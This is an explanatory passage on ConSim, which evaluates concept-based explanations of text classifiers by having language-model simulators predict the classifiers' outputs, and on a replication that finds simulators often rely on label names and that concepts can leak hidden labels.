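The prompts present each concept as a short list of words, with a symbol for its importance to a label. ConSim measures importance by gradient-times-input, divided by the sum of the absolute values for all concepts:

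importance of i = a_i s_i / Σ_j |a_j s_j|

where a_i is the activation and s_i the sensitivity. Suppose four concepts contribute 3, 1, −0.9 and 0.1 to a score. The absolute values add up to 5, so the importances are 0.6, 0.2, −0.18 and 0.02. The prompt marks the first concept "++", the second "+" and the third "−", and omits the fourth because its importance is below 0.05.

One published prompt, for a T5 occupation classifier, marks two concepts as supporting the label "dentist". The words for the first are "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth", and those for the second are "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". An Indian name or city is a bad reason to label someone a dentist, but a simulator given the second concept might predict the classifier's mistakes on biographies of Indian physicians.

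Scores from different datasets or prompts aren't comparable, so Poché and colleagues compare each pair of methods in otherwise identical settings and count how often one outscores the other. They then rank the methods by how many other methods they beat. The table gives the ranks with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator. SVD (singular value decomposition) resembles PCA but doesn't subtract the average hidden state first.

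| Dataset | NMF | SAE | ICA | Single neurons | No explanation | PCA | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| IMDB | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| TweetEval emotion | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| All settings | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

NMF ranked first on every dataset, although it could be used only on the two classifiers with positive hidden states. PCA and SVD ranked below showing no explanation, so a bad explanation can be worse than none. On IMDB, only NMF did better than no explanation. NMF also ranked first in a smaller set of experiments with two other simulators, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, ranks don't show the size of the differences, and Poché and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown human simulators would produce the same order.

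They also compared their two ways of naming concepts. Lists of the most activating words did better than names matched from o1's candidates. The matched names took more effort to produce, and on IMDB they ranked below giving no explanation.

The most awkward result is that Poché and colleagues found no significant difference between prompts with and without explanations when the prompt gave the real label names. They suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself without using the concepts, so they ran other tests with the names hidden, replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0", for example. In those tests, the explanations clearly helped. Once the simulator had the list of concepts for each label, adding the concepts behind each individual example didn't help further.

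### What simulators predict from the label names alone

Poché and a partly different team published a replication in September 2026. They used new classifiers, added AG News and GoEmotions, and repeated each test with 50 random samples of texts instead of five. They replaced NMF with semi-NMF because their classifiers' hidden states could be negative. The methods ranked in broadly the same order as before. With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator and prompts similar to the originals, the plain SAE, ICA and semi-NMF ranked above no explanation, and PCA and SVD came near the bottom.

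They then looked at simulators that received only the task description and the real label names. These simulators had seen no examples of the classifier's behaviour and no explanations, yet they scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To see why this is surprising, let c be the share of the classifier's correct answers that the simulator matches and e the share of its errors. With equal numbers of each, the score is

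(c + e) / 2

A score of 0.7 requires c + e = 1.4. Since c can't exceed 1, e must be at least 0.4. The simulator therefore gave the same wrong answer as the classifier for at least 40% of the classifier's errors. If it matched only 90% of the correct answers, it must have matched half of the errors.

A likely reason is that the two models make the same mistakes. A biography of a surgeon that mostly describes general medical practice could lead both to answer "physician". Some of the "errors" may also be mislabeled texts that both models classify correctly. In either case, the simulator predicts the classifier's label because the two models process the text similarly, without using any information specific to this classifier.

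On IMDB, the same tendency had the opposite result. With only the label names in the prompt, the simulators gave the true label more than 90% of the time, but their agreement with the classifier was 45–53% for every kind of prompt. They classified the reviews more accurately than the classifier did, so they failed to predict its errors, and the explanations didn't help.

If simulators mostly classify the texts themselves, the quality of the explanation should matter little. This is illustrated by one example in which the classifier had to choose between "dentist", "physician" and "surgeon". SVD's main concept for "dentist" consisted of words such as "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", marked as counting against the label. The plain SAE's main concept included "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", marked as supporting it. A person would find the second far more useful, but both methods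 had an average score of 0.712.

The same pattern appeared with other kinds of explanation. Poché and colleagues tested written justifications from a language model and word attributions from LIME, which approximates the classifier around one text with a simpler model. They also used three more simulators, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama did worse with every kind of explanation than with none. For all the other simulators, concepts helped most, but usually by only one to three points out of 100. Written justifications gave no reliable benefit.

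Small gains could mean that the explanations contain little useful information or that the simulators don't use the information in them. Poché and colleagues favour the second reading, which they call the shortcut hypothesis, but they don't claim that the simulators ignore explanations entirely. Instructing the simulators to reproduce another classifier's answers, even where their own answers would differ, generally lowered the scores, so the problem is not just that the simulators misunderstood the task.

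### Concepts that reveal the hidden labels

Hiding the label names was supposed to stop simulators from classifying the texts themselves. A simulator given only the names "Class_0", "Class_1" and "Class_2" cannot tell which is "surgeon", so without examples or explanations it should do no better than chance, about 0.33 with three labels.

An explanation can reveal hidden label names. Poché and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial method, classes-as-concepts, which has one concept per label, named after that label, like the invented label copies considered earlier. When the simulator sees the real label names, the explanation is useless because it gives "surgeon" as the reason for "surgeon". When the names are hidden, it gives "surgeon" as the reason for Class_0, so the simulator can classify each text as usual and translate its answer into the code.

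With real names visible, classes-as-concepts scored within 0.002 of no explanation, on average. With hidden names, it beat every real method. Its lead was 0.022 over the plain SAE, the best of them, and 0.138 over no explanation. All these comparisons used the same 300 matched sets of results, so the SAE's own lead over no explanation was

0.138 − 0.022 = 0.116

Revealing the names alone improves the simulator's predictions more than the SAE's concepts do. The whole benefit of the concepts could therefore have come from helping the simulator decode the labels. But the concepts might also have revealed the names less clearly and conveyed something true about the classifier, and a single measure of correct predictions can't separate the two effects.

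The original ConSim results have the same weakness. In the published prompt with NMF concepts, nine of the ten occupations (all but "physician") have a supporting concept whose five words include the occupation's name. Even if the prompt called the occupations Class_0 to Class_9, these lists would identify nearly all of them. NMF may have ranked first partly because its concepts spell out the labels so plainly.

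This leakage could also affect the comparison of naming methods. In the replication, word lists did significantly better than descriptions written by a language model in five of the six kinds of prompt that showed concepts. A list containing "dentist" identifies a hidden label more directly than a description of dental training does. Some of those prompts showed the label names, however, so leakage can't be the only reason.

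Removing the label names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because a word like "teeth" still hints at "dentist". A method that avoided every such hint would have to leave out many genuine reasons for the label.

The human studies would be even more vulnerable, because participants see an explanation of the same text whose label they have to predict. If the explanation were just the predicted label, every participant could score 100%, compared with 80.5% for HI-Concept. An explanation can therefore get the best score on a test that rewards only correct prediction, even if it contains no information about why the classifier chose the label. Sun argues more generally that no single measure is sufficient across tasks and applications.

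### Harder labels and better comparisons

The explanations helped most clearly on GoEmotions. Poché and colleagues used two sets of labels that its classifier often confuses, one with "anger", "annoyance" and "neutral", and the other with "admiration", "approval" and "caring". Most readers would struggle to tell annoyance from anger, and the classifier has an F1 score of only 0.541 on the full dataset. A simulator can't work out from general knowledge how this classifier separates the labels, so examples and concepts can help. Scores without explanations were also lower on GoEmotions, which left more room for improvement.

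Poché and colleagues therefore recommend testing on new tasks or on labels with very similar meanings, where a simulator can't easily infer the answer from prior knowledge. They also recommend including more texts that the classifier gets wrong. If q is the share of these texts in the test set, a simulator that always gives the true label scores 1 − q. Its score falls from 0.5 at q = 0.5 to 0.2 at q = 0.8. To score 0.7 at q = 0.8, a simulator would have to match the classifier's wrong label on at least 62.5% of these texts, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7.

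Whenever the label names are hidden, they advise including classes-as-concepts or a similar method as a baseline. An explanation method that can't beat the baseline has not shown that its concepts do more than identify the labels. None of the methods in the replication passed this test.

They also recommend repeating the tests with enough random samples and reporting the size of each difference along with its statistical significance, because many of the gains in the replication were significant but tiny. They recommend using several simulators, preferring the better ones, and reporting the results for each separately. Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 gave the same answer about 85% of the time, but agreement between simulators is weak evidence if they all take the same shortcut.

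The simulators in the replication were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning step by step. Poché and colleagues warn that larger models might behave differently. A stronger model might use an explanation better, but it would also classify the texts better without one, so it could rely on the explanation even less when the labels are easy, as in IMDB.
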